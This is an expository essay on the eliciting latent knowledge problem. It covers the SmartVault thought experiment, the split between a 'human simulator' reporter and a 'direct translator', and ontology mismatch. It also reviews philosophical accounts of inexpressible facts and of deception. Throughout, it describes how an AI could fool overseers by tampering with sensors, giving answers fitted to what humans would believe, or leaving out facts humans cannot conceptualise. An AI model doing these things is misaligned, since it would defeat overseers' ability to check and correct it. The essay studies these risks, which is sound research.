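# Deception through facts humans have no concepts for: ontology mismatch, sensor tampering and ontology identification

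## Sensor tampering and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check. Latent knowledge here means whatever a model uses to make predictions but does not report. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend, set out the problem in December 2021. Later work still uses ARC's terms.

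A system that predicts well has a world model, the internal structure it uses to work out what will happen and what its sensors will show. Every world model describes things in some ontology, a set of basic variables and categories. The human ontology includes diamonds, rooms and thieves. A trained AI's might not, and researchers call it ontology mismatch when an AI's variables don't correspond to human concepts in any simple way. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge bears on a wider worry that such an AI could mislead its overseers through facts they can neither state nor ask about. Before judging that worry, it helps to consider a case where the overseers have all the concepts they need and are still fooled.

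### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that uses many sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators against a skilled thief, so she trains an AI to do it. The AI's central component is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People mark forecasts as good or bad, and a second model learns to imitate their marks. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

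A person can follow every step of a simple plan, such as one where a thief walks in, a trapdoor opens, and the diamond stays where it was. Other plans are too complicated to follow, so people have to judge them by how the footage looks.

Suppose the search finds several plans that all end in footage of a diamond on its pedestal. One stops the thief, another lets the thief take the diamond and puts a fake in its place, and another feeds the camera a false picture. They all get the same score, because people score the footage. Against a good enough thief, a real defence will sometimes fail and the forecast will show an empty pedestal, whereas a plan that controls the picture never shows one. So the harder the diamond is to protect, the more the search favours plans that only make it look safe. This doesn't require scheming, an AI's deliberate deception of its overseers in pursuit of its own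 goals, because the search was designed to find plans whose footage people score highly.

A natural response is to install more cameras, perhaps cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but decline to rely on them. They argue that whether a given set of sensors can withstand tampering by a given AI is an empirical question, and that the answer may change once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough. They also dislike having people continually add sensors to protect the diamond from the system built to guard it. On this view, a person sent to look is just another sensor, because in the worst case the SmartVault incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions that followed the report, adds a limiting case in which the AI has cut the cameras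 and actuators off from the world and substituted a convincing simulation, so that nothing the humans do afterwards reveals a problem.

Extra sensors might still be worthwhile for the systems of any particular year, but ARC wants a training method that works however capable the model becomes. ARC also takes little comfort in the option of never building an AI that picks plans by their predicted results even when humans can't understand the plans. If such AIs turn out to be very effective, somebody may deploy them anyway.

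### What the predictor has to represent

One proposal is to ask the model itself whether the sensors are reliable. This only makes sense if the model has the answer, and the proposal includes an argument that it does.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a robbery in which the robber puts a screen in front of the camera, plays a film on it of the room with the diamond in place, and takes the diamond behind the screen. A predictor that represented only a man lifting a diamond off a pedestal would wrongly forecast footage of an empty pedestal, because the camera still shows a diamond. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor has to compute something different for a room with a screen than for a room without one. The predictor "knows" about the tampering in the sense that its computation differs in this way.

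Christiano and colleagues put "knowledge" in quotation marks. They have no formal definition of it, only signs that a model has it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking improves the model's predictions.

The argument is stronger for the camera than for the diamond. Once the screen is up, the footage no longer depends on where the diamond goes, so a predictor could in principle forecast the footage correctly without tracking the diamond. This weakens the proposal only a little, because an honest answer to "Does the video show what is happening in the room?" would be enough for people to reject the plan.

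According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a model can know more than people who watch the same footage, either because it has access to more information or because it infers more from the same data. The paper's example of the second case is a drone that streams its camera picture and LiDAR readings (distances measured with laser pulses) to a human operator. The operator has every reading the drone has, but she cannot interpret the raw point clouds, while the drone's model turns them into good guesses about the shape and distance of nearby objects. The paper calls a variable latent when the person asking the question cannot observe it directly, whether or not the AI can.

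### The reporter

To question the predictor, its designers add a second output, called the reporter, to the network. The reporter shares the part of the computation that infers what is happening, and it answers questions asked in ordinary language.

Designers cannot train the reporter on the questions they care about most, because people would mislabel the training data in cases where nobody can detect the tampering. But they can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything the AI does, and any sensor tampering is obvious. They hope that a reporter that answers these questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight because the predictor has already built up an understanding of the scene, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

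To find out how the hope could fail, they need to assume something about how the predictor works inside, and they assume a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows from the variables that influence others to the ones they influence. Each node carries a table of how probable each of its values is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. In a very small net for the vault, "diamond on pedestal" and "screen in front of lens" would both point to "camera shows diamond". Multiplying the entries from all the tables gives a probability for every complete way things could be:

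P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means setting the observed nodes to their observed values, discarding every combination of values that conflicts with them, and rescaling the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. In the test case, the predictor does this in a large net whose nodes range from "Is the diamond in the room?" to the voltage on a wire, and the humans do it in their own net.

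"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that no real neural network works as tidily as a Bayes net. But it seeks a training method that succeeds whatever goes on inside the model, so the method must also work if the model does use a Bayes net. The report also doubts that the messiness of a real network would make honesty any easier to train.

### One robbery, two reporters

Suppose the robber's screen goes up so fast that it happens between two frames of the footage. Someone then asks the reporter, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce.

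The first is the direct translator, which answers from what the predictor has inferred about the scene rather than from what the camera shows. Say the predictor has a node for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. Among those values are a flat display just in front of the lens and a diamond inside a bag near the door. Humans have something more like a single node, "where is the diamond?", with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond, checks which human category its coordinates fall under, sets the human node to "in a robber's pack", and answers "No".

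The human simulator uses only the footage from before, the action sequence, and the predicted footage from after, and ignores the rest of the predictor's state. It then works out what a person would conclude from these. Suppose a person thinks beforehand that the thief has a 10% chance of success, and that one successful theft in a thousand would involve a trick that leaves the footage looking perfect. The footage shows a diamond. Either the diamond was not stolen, which has probability 0.9, or it was stolen with a perfect trick, which has probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The chance that the diamond is gone, given the footage, is 0.0001 / 0.9001, or about one in nine thousand. A sensible person would say that the diamond is still there, so the human simulator answers "Yes".

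Let z be the state of the world as the predictor infers it, v the predicted footage and a the plan. The translator answers from f(z), where f turns the predictor's variables into human ones. The simulator answers from P(h | v, a), the probability that a person using the human net would assign to each state of affairs h. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" cannot specify in general what f should be, or even why one should expect it to exist, but in the vault example it is clear enough what f should output.

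The pair is troublesome because the two look so alike in training. *ELK prize results* describes the robber trying repeatedly, with a screen that takes a second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on until the tenth attempt, when it goes up too quickly for the camera to catch. People can judge the first nine attempts, so these can go into the training set, along with ordinary days on which nobody steals anything.

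| Case | Footage | What a person says | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | A diamond throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts one to nine | A screen visibly going up | No | No | No |
| Attempt ten | A diamond throughout | Yes (wrongly) | No | Yes |

On every case that people can label correctly, both reporters give the correct label. They therefore have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, so the labels don't push gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network to lower its loss) towards one rather than the other. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because the labels are human judgements and the best possible model of them is a model of human judgement. If a tired labeller misses the screen in the ninth attempt and writes "Yes", the human simulator copies the mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct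 translator, which answers correctly.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post by an early reader of the report, points out that "tell the truth" and "say what a human would say" produce the same answers wherever humans understand everything that is going on, including in any test they might run to find out which of the two the reporter has learned. The answers differ later, when the AI is acting in the world in ways nobody can follow. If training has produced the human simulator, the reporter gives no protection, and the search again favours plans that fool people, now accompanied by a reassuring answer.

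Friedl and colleagues have since proved theorems about this. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which variables cause which and what an agent can see when it decides. They call an answer honest when it gives the value the agent considers most probable. Their first result on training is that if the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every agent that stays optimal across all conditions becomes an evaluation simulator, their more general term for the human simulator. Their second result covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Training may still produce the simulator in this case if the training method does not favor any one of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others.

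The second theorem shows that the feedback leaves the human simulator possible, but not how likely training is to produce it. It also doesn't count against methods that favour one outcome over the other, such as looking inside the model and penalising the kind of computation a simulator needs. ARC suspected early on that better data would not be enough and that a solution would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, so that no ontology mismatch exists, and the human simulator remains a possible outcome even then. Concepts that humans lack can make honest translation harder to learn, but the problem can arise without them.

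### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

A reporter can give a wrong answer through no fault of its training method if the model lacks the relevant information or the question is vague. Christiano and colleagues therefore set three conditions that an example must meet to count against a training method.

The model has to understand the question. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that it understands well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that might clarify the terms. If a model can do this for "still in the room" and "diamond", misunderstanding the question can't explain a wrong answer about whether the diamond is still in the vault.

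The answer also has to be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question is about something concrete and the case is a central one. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a central case of robbery. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with fresh carbon over many years is not, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not require a model to give any particular answer about it.

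Finally, the model must have latent knowledge that contradicts its answer. The clearest sign of this is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. The human simulator does this on the tenth attempt, at least if the predictor has kept track of the diamond. The predictor forecasts the footage correctly because it has represented the screen and what happened behind it, but the reporter, working from the same network, answers that the diamond has not moved.

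People can disagree about how broadly to apply "knows" here, and the authors accept that human judgement has to settle each case. They think this is tolerable for now because the training methods they have examined fail in ways that leave little room for disagreement.

By this standard ELK was unsolved when ARC posed it. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. ARC received 197 proposals in its early 2022 contest and awarded 32 prizes. A prize meant only that a proposal had survived the counterexamples listed so far, and ARC published new ones for the main families of ideas. The problem remains open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses it as a fundamental obstacle that others have raised to any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) built on an AI's honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies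 the same pair of reporters to language models, where the concern is that a model has features that track the truth while its outputs are fitted to what an evaluator can currently observe.

### The fact and the method

The human simulator conceals the ordinary fact that the diamond is gone. Anyone can ask about this fact, and everyone agrees on what would make it true. How the theft worked, however, may be beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, using physical principles no human has discovered. Overseers could not follow an explanation of that attack, but they would not need one to reject the plan, because a direct translator would still answer "No" to the question about the pedestal.

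*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement that accompanied the full text, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. In the vault, the human net already contains a node for where the diamond is, and the only question is whether training finds the function that fills it in correctly. A fact that the AI's model represents but that no available human concept picks out has no such node. The direct translator has nowhere to put it, so even a perfectly honest set of answers can leave it out. Christiano and colleagues knowingly set such facts aside. They focus on questions that already mean something to people, and accept that important events may be happening "where the human has no way to ask about them at all".

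## What it means for humans to have no words for a fact

The SmartVault's predictor may track things that no node in the human world model represents. This mismatch can take several forms, only some of which would help an AI mislead anyone. People may lack a word for something but still be able to describe it in a sentence, they may need years of study before any description makes sense to them, or they may be unable to follow the explanation however long they study.

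### Two world models that do not line up

If each human variable h₁, …, hₘ has its own counterpart among the AI's variables x₁, …, xₙ, translation only requires looking up the counterparts. An ontology mismatch is a case where translation is harder than that, and it can occur in either direction. In translation from the AI's variables to human ones, one human variable may be a function of many AI variables, as the diamond's location was for the direct translator. In the other direction, an AI variable may not be a function of the human ones at all. Even if people then had a true answer to every question they know how to ask, the AI's variable could still take more than one value.

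The positions of a table's atoms determine where the table is, though working it out takes a long calculation. But the table's position doesn't determine where any one atom is, so someone who had concepts only for furniture could know everything about the furniture and still have no way to express where an atom is.

Christiano and colleagues sort mismatches into three kinds. In one, people and the AI describe the world at different physical levels. People might think in terms of solid bodies and fluids, plus some complicated stuff they don't quite understand, while the AI thinks in terms of atoms and empty space. Or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Mismatches like this make good simplified examples, such as one built on the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules), but the researchers don't think one is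 very likely in practice. They add that if one did occur, it would be an unusually favourable case. Scientists are good at tracking how new structures make up the old ones, so they might reach the new ontology before gradient descent does, and the right translation would probably be fairly easy to favour in training.

An AI's concepts could also be higher-level than human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions using alien principles of sociology that don't include what individuals believe or want. These principles must still imply something about individuals, because the AI should also be good at predicting what individuals say. But if the AI's ontology is different enough from ours, training a reporter to answer questions about individuals may produce the human simulator instead of a true translation.

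They worry by far the most about a mismatch with no clean level, which they call "messy". The AI's rules of thumb about how to think might be tangled up with its beliefs about objects, or it might reason directly from a mass of correlations that capture real regularities but have no hierarchy. Somebody looking inside might not recognise any abstractions. Their example, in 2021, was the large language model, in which people could recognise some of the computation but couldn't recognise much of the rest. They acknowledge that models might still think mostly in human concepts that nobody has located yet, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident. How far measurements have since changed that is an empirical question.

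*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that how far an AI's concepts diverge from ours will depend on the subject. It predicts that advanced AIs will stay close to human concepts for everyday things such as dogs, tables and the diamond in the vault, because there may be no better way to tell whether something is a dog than to use the features people use. It predicts much more divergence in physics and mathematics, where humans have replaced their own concepts since the ancient Greeks, while their concept of a dog has barely changed. It also predicts that an AI will form specialised concepts for its own tasks, just as people needed the game of chess before they could see a piece of wood as a pawn. The essay argues from plausibility and offers no measurements. If it is right, the AI's concept of the diamond would translate easily into ours, and the hard part would be understanding how the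 diamond left the vault.

### Eight states of the vault

To see what goes wrong when a concept is missing, suppose only three yes-or-no features of the vault can vary: whether the diamond is present, whether the camera's picture is accurate, and a feature z for which people have no concept. The vault then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states.

| | z false | z true |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, picture accurate | State 1 | State 2 |
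| Diamond present, picture inaccurate | State 3 | State 4 |
| Diamond absent, picture accurate | State 5 | State 6 |
| Diamond absent, picture inaccurate | State 7 | State 8 |

People have concepts for the diamond and the picture, so they can tell the four rows apart but not the columns. "The diamond is present" covers states 1 to 4, and "the picture is inaccurate" covers states 3, 4, 7 and 8. Any statement built from these with "and", "or" and "not" also covers only whole rows. Each of the four rows is either covered or not, so people can say 2⁴ = 16 different things about the vault, including one that is always true and one that is always false. The AI tells all eight states apart, so it can represent 2⁸ = 256 different things.

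"z is true" covers states 2, 4, 6 and 8, one from each row. Any human statement that covers state 2 also covers state 1, so no human statement, however long, means "z is true". A direct translator would answer every question people can ask the same way in state 1 as in state 2, and every answer would be correct.

People can be unable to express z even if it doesn't vary within all four rows. If z could vary only when the diamond was present and the picture accurate, people still couldn't express the difference between states 1 and 2. They could express z only if knowing the row was always enough to know z.

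Honest answers might still give some evidence about z to anyone who had the concept. Suppose z is true 95% of the time when the diamond is absent and the picture inaccurate, and 10% of the time in each of the other rows. A listener who understood z and heard "absent, inaccurate" would then be fairly sure that z was true. If the same listener heard "present, accurate", they would give z a 10% probability in both state 1 and state 2, although the AI knows which state it is.

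An obvious reply is that people could name z. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, supposes that Alice is now thinking about only one fact. We can then stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence with that fact as its content. Overseers who could locate z inside the AI's network could name it in a similar way, and their language would then nominally have three features and 256 statements.

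Pruss points out a gap in this. There might be a fact that nobody can think about without also thinking about certain others, and then we may have no way to single it out and name it. A messy world model could easily be like that, with z appearing in the computation only alongside a dozen other variables.

Even where the naming works, it doesn't achieve much. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, imagines superior aliens who give us a name for every truth we can't state, so that we can call each one true. He thinks it would be a hollow victory to count those truths as expressible. An overseer who has only the label "z" can ask "Is z true?" and hear "Yes" without knowing whether to be alarmed. She can tell when z holds only by asking the AI, and she can't work out what follows if it does. She could log when z occurs and see whether it tends to come before trouble,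 which would help somewhat, but it seems wrong to say that she has the concept.

### Four grades of wordlessness

How serious it is to lack a concept depends on what people would have to do to get it.

Sometimes people have no word for a fact but can still describe it with the words they have. A chess player could say that one piece was attacking two others at once before anyone called this a fork. Similarly, if the picture of the vault always shows either a diamond or an empty pedestal, it shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is present and the picture is accurate, or the diamond is absent and the picture is inaccurate. People with no words for "the camera shows a diamond" could use that definition, which is one of their sixteen statements.

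In other cases a definition exists but is too long for anyone to use. Hofweber gives the example of the exact distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other. With about 10²⁴ grains there are some 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances, and reading them out at one a second would take roughly 10³⁰ times the present age of the universe. Each distance is easy to state, but nobody could state or take in all of them, and Hofweber calls such facts de facto ineffable. A feature an AI has learned could have the same problem. Forty yes-or-no features can combine in about a trillion ways. If a pattern includes some of those combinations and no rule describes which ones more briefly than the full list, defining the pattern takes about a trillion entries. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry, that some of a model's thinking may have no short explanation.

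People could acquire other concepts, but only through training or new experience. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical present-day physicist who travels to the year 500 with some electronics and tries to explain how they work. Her listeners are as clever as she is, but any definition of a transistor uses terms they don't have, and so do the definitions of those terms. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) mentions transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections. He says these numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them.

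This kind of learning can be much slower than the AI's own. Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason why scientific work and gradient descent should reach the same knowledge with the same effort. They give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Training a stronger version might well take much less effort than training a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. People might therefore be able to learn what a predictor knows, but only after it has been in use for years.

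Finally, some facts might be beyond human grasp. Nobody can state such a fact, so the examples come from other creatures. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and Hofweber asks why humans shouldn't be similarly limited compared with something cleverer. By his test, a fact is beyond us in principle if a creature that could think it and had mastered our language still couldn't communicate it to us, however hard it tried.

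The deception argument requires only a fact that the overseers can't put into usable words before they have to decide, even if the fact passes this test. If they lack only a word for the fact, they can already ask about it, though they may not think to. They can't ask about it if the definition has a trillion entries, or if the concept takes five years to learn and the decision is due within days.

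### Whether any fact is beyond human grasp

Philosophers disagree about whether there are facts humans can never grasp. Someone who thinks the idea is confused may dismiss the worry about AI along with it, so it matters what the main arguments would rule out.

Nagel thinks there are facts for which humans will never happen to develop the concepts, and says it would be foolish to doubt this, since the species won't last for ever. He also argues that we may be unable to form the concepts for some facts even with unlimited time, because of how our minds are built. Bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, and presumably there is something it is like to be a bat. But our imagination works with material from our own experience, which includes nothing like perceiving by sonar. He thinks our being unable to conceive a fact is no reason to deny it. Intelligent Martians might be equally unable to conceive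 what it is like to be human, and we know they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing precise to conceive.

Nagel's argument about experience is good, but it doesn't carry over easily to facts about a vault. He contrasts experience with lightning, which a Martian without eyes could understand as a physical event, because lightning has an objective character that creatures can reach from many points of view. Whatever z is, it matters to the predictor because it affects what happens in the world, so it is like lightning in this respect. Nagel does allow that our structure might keep us from understanding other facts too, but the bat example isn't much evidence for that.

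*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues against the claim that there could be ways of thinking so different from ours that nobody could translate between them. Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another, so an alien scheme would be a language we couldn't translate at all. People usually say that such a scheme would count as a language, rather than noise, because it organises the world or experience, or because it fits the evidence. But organising requires several things to organise (you can't organise a closet without arranging what is in it), and a language that sorts familiar things such as lost buttons and stubbed toes must be a good deal like our own. Davidson also argues that the idea of fitting all possible evidence adds nothing to the idea of being true.

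An alien scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson doubts that this makes sense. His reason comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand truth in a foreign language apart from translating that language into one we know.

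Davidson also considers cases where translation fails only in part. If a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl", he may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word differently from you. To interpret him at all, you have to assume that he is right about most things, and even then no general principle determines whether an oddity lies in his beliefs or in his concepts. So Davidson thinks we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from our own.

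None of this rules out z. Davidson says that one language may contain predicates that match none in another, and that we can make sense of such gaps when they are local and the rest of the translation works. The eight-state model is such a case, because people and the AI share the diamond and the picture and differ over a single feature. It is also unclear how far an argument about speakers applies to a predictor. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, whereas a predictor need not assert anything. Its forecasts come out right or wrong, and we can test whether they depend on z by altering z and seeing whether they get worse. A follower of Davidson could reply that this shows only that the machine is sensitive to something, and that calling it a concept goes too far. That may be right, but an AI that chooses its plans by something overseers can't describe is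 a problem for them whether or not philosophers would call it a concept.

Hofweber is the hardest of the three to place, because he makes a strong case for inexpressible facts and then concludes that there are none. Besides the honeybee, his case for them is that human minds evolved to deal with medium-sized objects, some to eat and some to avoid, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if such minds could represent everything. He thinks the most important gaps would be structural. We can always borrow a name for an object we have missed, but some facts might need a kind of sentence that human languages don't have, just as "this happened because that happened" needs more than a subject and a predicate. On this view z is a mild case, because only a property is missing from an otherwise ordinary sentence.

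Hofweber also asks why, if inexpressible facts surround us, we never seem to run into one. He compares us to someone confined to the integers. Adding, subtracting or multiplying integers only gives more integers, so that person would never come across ½, even though there are fractions between any two integers. Perhaps what humans can represent is closed in a similar way, so that whenever we can represent an event we can also represent its cause. If this is right, facts beyond all human grasp should hardly matter for guarding a vault, because we could in principle describe whatever removed the diamond. The analogy doesn't quite guarantee this. One is also ½ + ½, so an integer can have parts that lie outside the system, and an event we can describe might likewise have causes we can't. Hofweber also claims only that we could state the right answer, not that we would know it was right.

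Hofweber's argument against inexpressible facts depends on how we understand the word "every". If a child wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. "Something" here stands in for whatever words could complete the sentence, rather than referring to an object in the world. Hofweber thinks that talk of facts works the same way, a view he calls internalism. "Every fact is expressible" then amounts to a very long list: that snow is white is expressible, that grass is green is expressible, and so on through the sentences of our own language (which are allowed to mention any object). Each item is trivially true, so the whole list is true, and no alien can represent more facts than we can. The rival view, that facts exist in the world independently of anyone representing them, leads naturally to the conclusion that some facts are inexpressible. Hofweber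 thinks the choice between these views is largely an empirical question about how language works, and he sides with internalism. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, also argues against describing the limits of human thought in terms of facts or truths that we can't express.

### If everything can be said in principle

Even if Davidson and Hofweber are both right and no fact is permanently beyond us, some facts may still be beyond overseers in practice. Hofweber's sense of "can" allows unlimited time and memory, so even the sand distances count as expressible. His test for the inexpressible also assumes a superior creature that tries as hard as it can to explain. Overseers have limited time and memory, and they don't know whether the AI is willing to explain.

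The eight-state model therefore has to specify when people need to tell the states apart. If a three-year course would teach people to recognise z, then after the course they could distinguish all eight states, and "z is true" would be an ordinary sentence to them. But they have to approve or reject the plan this week, when they can distinguish only four groups of states. If the AI chooses state 2 over state 1, nothing they can say or ask will show the difference. The same is true if recognising z takes a definition a trillion entries long instead of a course.

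What overseers can do about z depends on which sort of fact it is. If people can learn the concept, they can refuse to approve anything until they have learned it, though a competitor may not accept the delay. If the definition is very long, they can break it up and check parts of it. Neither remedy would help against a fact that no human could ever grasp. The deception argument has a much safer premise if it doesn't rely on such facts, but then the overseers may have remedies.

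Hofweber grants that his aliens, who represent no more facts than we do, might still find it easy to invade the Earth. He never suggests that being able to express every fact would keep anyone safe.

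## When hiding such a fact counts as deception

If an AI chooses state 2 of the vault over state 1, it hides z from its overseers, but it is less clear that it deceives them. Deceiving a person normally leaves her with a false belief, and someone who has no concept of z can't have any beliefs about it, including the false belief that z is absent. If the AI deceives her, some other belief of hers must be false, one she can form with the concepts she has.

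### What deceiving someone requires

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing her to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A trick that fools nobody therefore isn't deception, although a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

A person can deceive someone without making any statement, for example by packing a bag as though for a holiday to mislead a thief. She can also deceive someone with a true statement. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a misleading true statement like this a palter.

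Some proposed amendments to the definition matter for the vault. One would also count it as deception to make someone keep a false belief they would otherwise have given up. Another would include cases where the deceiver has no belief about the matter himself, as when Michael knows nothing about a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. That would cover an AI that convinces the owner her diamond is safe after its predictor has stopped tracking the diamond. A third amendment requires the deceiver to work through evidence, which would include faked footage. Under this amendment, Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe in English vampires, but he does if he convinces Ben by writing a book that purports to prove they exist.

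The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went much further in 1977. They called giving someone a false belief or keeping her in one positive deception, and making her lose a true belief or preventing her from gaining one negative deception. For example, hiding part of the newspaper so that someone won't read about a harmless earthquake abroad is negative deception. The deceiver can bring about any of these four things or let it happen, as when a parent doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. That makes eight kinds of deception, and they allowed all of them to be unintentional.

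If preventing a true belief is deception, an AI that hides z might seem to deceive people even if they believe nothing false. Mahon reports the objection that hiding z only keeps them ignorant. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia has no false belief that a deceiver could have given her, as she would if she thought it was Riga.

Negative deception is also hard to apply to z. Hiding the newspaper prevents a true belief only because the victim would have read about the earthquake and understood it. An overseer who would need three years of study to recognise z wouldn't have learned about it this week from any report, however candid, so leaving z out doesn't deprive her of a belief she would otherwise have had. If an afternoon's explanation would have been enough, leaving z out could count as negative deception. So even on Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition, it matters how much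 she would have to learn to understand z.

### A definition for AI agents

The traditional definition of deception relies on beliefs and intentions, which are hard to attribute to a machine. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition that refers only to how agents behave. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a small war game.

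A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. Its opponent sees only that move and then decides whether to attack. The opponent gains from attacking only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

Suppose the opponent attacks whenever it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. The opponent is better off not attacking when it sees a defence, because nine in ten defenders are strong. When the signaller is weak, the definition applies as follows.

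- **Belief.** An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. The opponent holds off, as it would against a signaller it had seen to be strong, and it would have attacked one it had seen to be weak. It therefore believes, falsely, that the signaller is strong.
- **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. Roughly, if the outcome were guaranteed, the agent wouldn't mind switching. Were the opponent certain to hold off, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends in order to make the opponent hold off.
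- **Deception.** One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The weak signaller meets all of these conditions.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that the definition covers true statements and strategic omissions as well as lies, but excludes errors and hallucinations.

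Under the belief test, as under the traditional definition, nobody can deceive the overseer about z. She believes that z is absent only if she would act differently on observing z, and she couldn't recognise z if she saw it. But she can believe that the diamond is in the vault, since she approves the plan and would have rejected it had she seen an empty pedestal.

This also affects attempts to train deception away. Sahbane and colleagues built a "shield" that checks each new policy for deception during training and keeps the old policy if the new one fails. In their two toy games, it produced an agent that did as well as an honest agent could. But the designers have to specify the proposition the agent might be deceiving someone about, and they could enter "the diamond is in the vault" but not z.

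### Four cases

In the first case, an AI knowingly fools the camera, using physics that no human has discovered, to win the owner's approval. She now believes that the diamond is there when it is gone. This is deception on every definition above, and her false belief is about something ordinary. She also doesn't know the physics, just as a magician's audience doesn't know how a coin trick works, but the magician deceives them about where the coin is. The unknown physics makes the deception harder to detect, but it would still be deception if the AI had used a method humans understood.

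The second case is harder. Suppose the diamond is on its pedestal and the picture is accurate, but z is true and will eventually lead to something the owner would hate. She asks the AI for a report, and it correctly describes every visitor, door and alarm but leaves out z. She concludes that nothing unusual is happening. She can believe this without any concept of z, because general words such as "unusual" and "harmful" apply to things the speaker couldn't describe. Someone who knows no chemistry can believe that nothing in her water is harmful and be wrong because of a compound she has never heard of.

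The eight-state model left out such words because it gave people concepts only for the diamond and the picture. If they can also say "something is happening that I would object to if I understood it", that statement can be false in state 1 and true in state 2. They still don't know what z is, but they can be wrong about whether the statement is true.

If the AI wrote its report so that the owner would draw the false conclusion, it did what Mary did to John. If the owner would have assumed that all was well anyway and the AI merely let her, this is deception by omission, which Chisholm and Feehan accept but the traditional definition doesn't clearly include. One might also doubt that she has any belief about unusual events if the thought never crossed her mind. The behavioural test suggests that she does, because she leaves the AI in charge, as she would if she had learned that nothing unusual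 was happening, and she would have stopped it on learning that something was. But "unusual" is vague, so in some cases there may be no answer to whether the belief is false.

In the third case, z has no bearing on anything the owner has a view about, now or later. For example, z might be which of two equally safe patterns the vault's electronics settle into. The owner is ignorant of z, but none of her beliefs is false, so the AI hasn't deceived her. The same is probably true of most of what a predictor represents. But if z were a kind of suffering that people have no concept of, she would object to it if she understood it, even though it might affect nothing she currently thinks about. Her belief that nothing objectionable is going on would then be false, as in the second case.

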